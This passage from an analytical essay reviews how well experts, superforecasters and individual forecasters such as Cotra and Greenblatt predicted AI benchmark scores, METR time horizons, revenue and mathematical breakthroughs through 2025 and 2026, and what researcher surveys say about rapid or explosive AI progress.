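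A small test can also exaggerate a forecasting error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to score 14% on the hardest problems of a programming benchmark by the end of 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the set's 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had already solved three different problems.

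The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and according to Todd it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September. Experts had disagreed widely about when this would happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which one quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. Todd had put the chance of it happening by December 2027 at 7%.

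Linear thinking can't fully explain this error, because AI had solved no such problems before and there was no trend to extend. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights, but the gap turned out to be small. This is better evidence for a qualitative change than the benchmark misses are, but it doesn't show that the underlying ability rose suddenly, because the researchers may have misjudged how much ability an open problem required.

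### Forecasters who came closer

The same progress did not surprise everyone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. The forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| | Around the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
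| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025, although the score that year already exceeded what Todd expected for the end of 2026. They were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified and too cautious about Cybench. Their worst error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

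Whether FrontierMath scores broke from their trend in 2026 depends on where the trend starts. The odds of a correct answer grew 34-fold in about a year as the score rose from 2% to 40.7%, then 23-fold in roughly nine months as it rose to 94%, which is a modest acceleration. But OpenAI's o3 had raised the score to 24% while the survey was still running. Measured from that point, the odds only doubled during 2025, which makes the 2026 rise look like a sharp break.

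Some people expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July their preliminary figure was 75%. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Progress in those months was faster than superforecasters expected but slower than *AI 2027* predicted, so surprise alone can't show whether AI made a qualitative leap.

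Older forecasts have an equally mixed record. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones that 352 researchers had forecast in 2016 and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. According to Nardo (2026), *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the people with good records on AI capabilities are those who took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Their success is evidence against frequent large jumps, which would have made such forecasts inaccurate.

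### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's prediction is easier to analyse because she also stated the trend. She came third among the 421 forecasters. In January 2026 the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40.

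Opus 4.6 followed in February, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66). In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Her original median implied a doubling about every six months. METR's November update later reported one every 3.6 months, which makes it possible to separate the faster trend from the high reading in February:

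| | Early February 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's January median | 6.7 hours | 24 hours |
| From Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.6 months | 8.1 hours | 65 hours |
| From Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.6 months | 12 hours | 96 hours |

On a logarithmic scale, the faster trend explains only about a third of the difference between 6.7 and 12 hours in February. The rest has to be due to noise or an unusually good model. Noise could explain the whole difference, because 6.7 hours lies inside the confidence interval. The measurement was uncertain because Opus 4.6 was close to the top of the range METR's tasks could measure, where METR had few tasks and had often estimated how long people would need for them.

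Over the whole year, faster growth accounts for about 1.4 of the two doublings between 24 hours and 96, and the higher starting point for about 0.6. These figures are extrapolations, and METR changed its tasks during the year, but they suggest that Cotra's main error was underestimating a change in the growth rate. She also had evidence beyond the 12-hour estimate, since Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

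Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain meaningful as tasks get longer. Several people can usefully divide up a month-long project, but not an hour of debugging. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, but might for a surprisingly large class of software projects. Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon could miss such a threshold effect.

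### The jump that did not come in 2025

Greenblatt made the opposite error when he thought that more reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only about 2.3 hours on METR's original tasks. Reaching 8 hours would have taken another eleven months at the 2024 rate.

Greenblatt thought the data fit a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by growth near the historical average. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. A reader objected that he might be reading too much into one model, since OpenAI may have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

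The 170-day forecast now looks too slow. It implies growth of about 4.4 times a year, while METR's November estimate implies roughly tenfold growth. Greenblatt was right that no large jump had come, but he could infer little from that about how steep the trend would be afterwards. His experience also shows that it is misleading to count only the times AI beat expectations, because jumps that fail to arrive rarely make news.

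### What researchers expect

Researchers have answered survey questions about explosive progress for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts how soon machines would greatly surpass people after becoming able to do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

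In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About half of those who answered thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. But answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

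*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. It describes the resulting growth as exponential, but growth would be superexponential if each round were faster than the last. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth.

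Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs, and one participant spoke of a "quantum leap". So the people most inclined to expect explosive progress tended to think it could start without a leap, while those who thought a leap was necessary were often sceptical that such progress would happen. Both groups have reasons for bias. The companies attract believers and depend on investors, and academics told Field and colleagues that raising the possibility of explosive progress could damage their reputations.

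METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters a more precise question: before 2029, would effective compute grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018? *Effective compute* counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Such growth would triple the slope on a logarithmic scale, for example from tenfold a year to a thousandfold a year.

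The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI first outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Such evidence would therefore bring the two groups close to agreement on whether progress would accelerate, but they would still disagree strongly about how the acceleration would affect society. With so few participants, one or two different answers could shift either median.

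In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can compress years of research into days or weeks, as the closest match to AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which became the panel's best-known figure. It is a forecast of the panel's choices, but early descriptions presented it as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records the institute's correction. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest would choose a slower scenario would also answer 23%, while seeing no chance of a majority for "rapid".

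The panel's errors on benchmarks have changed its broader expectations only slightly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among members who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.
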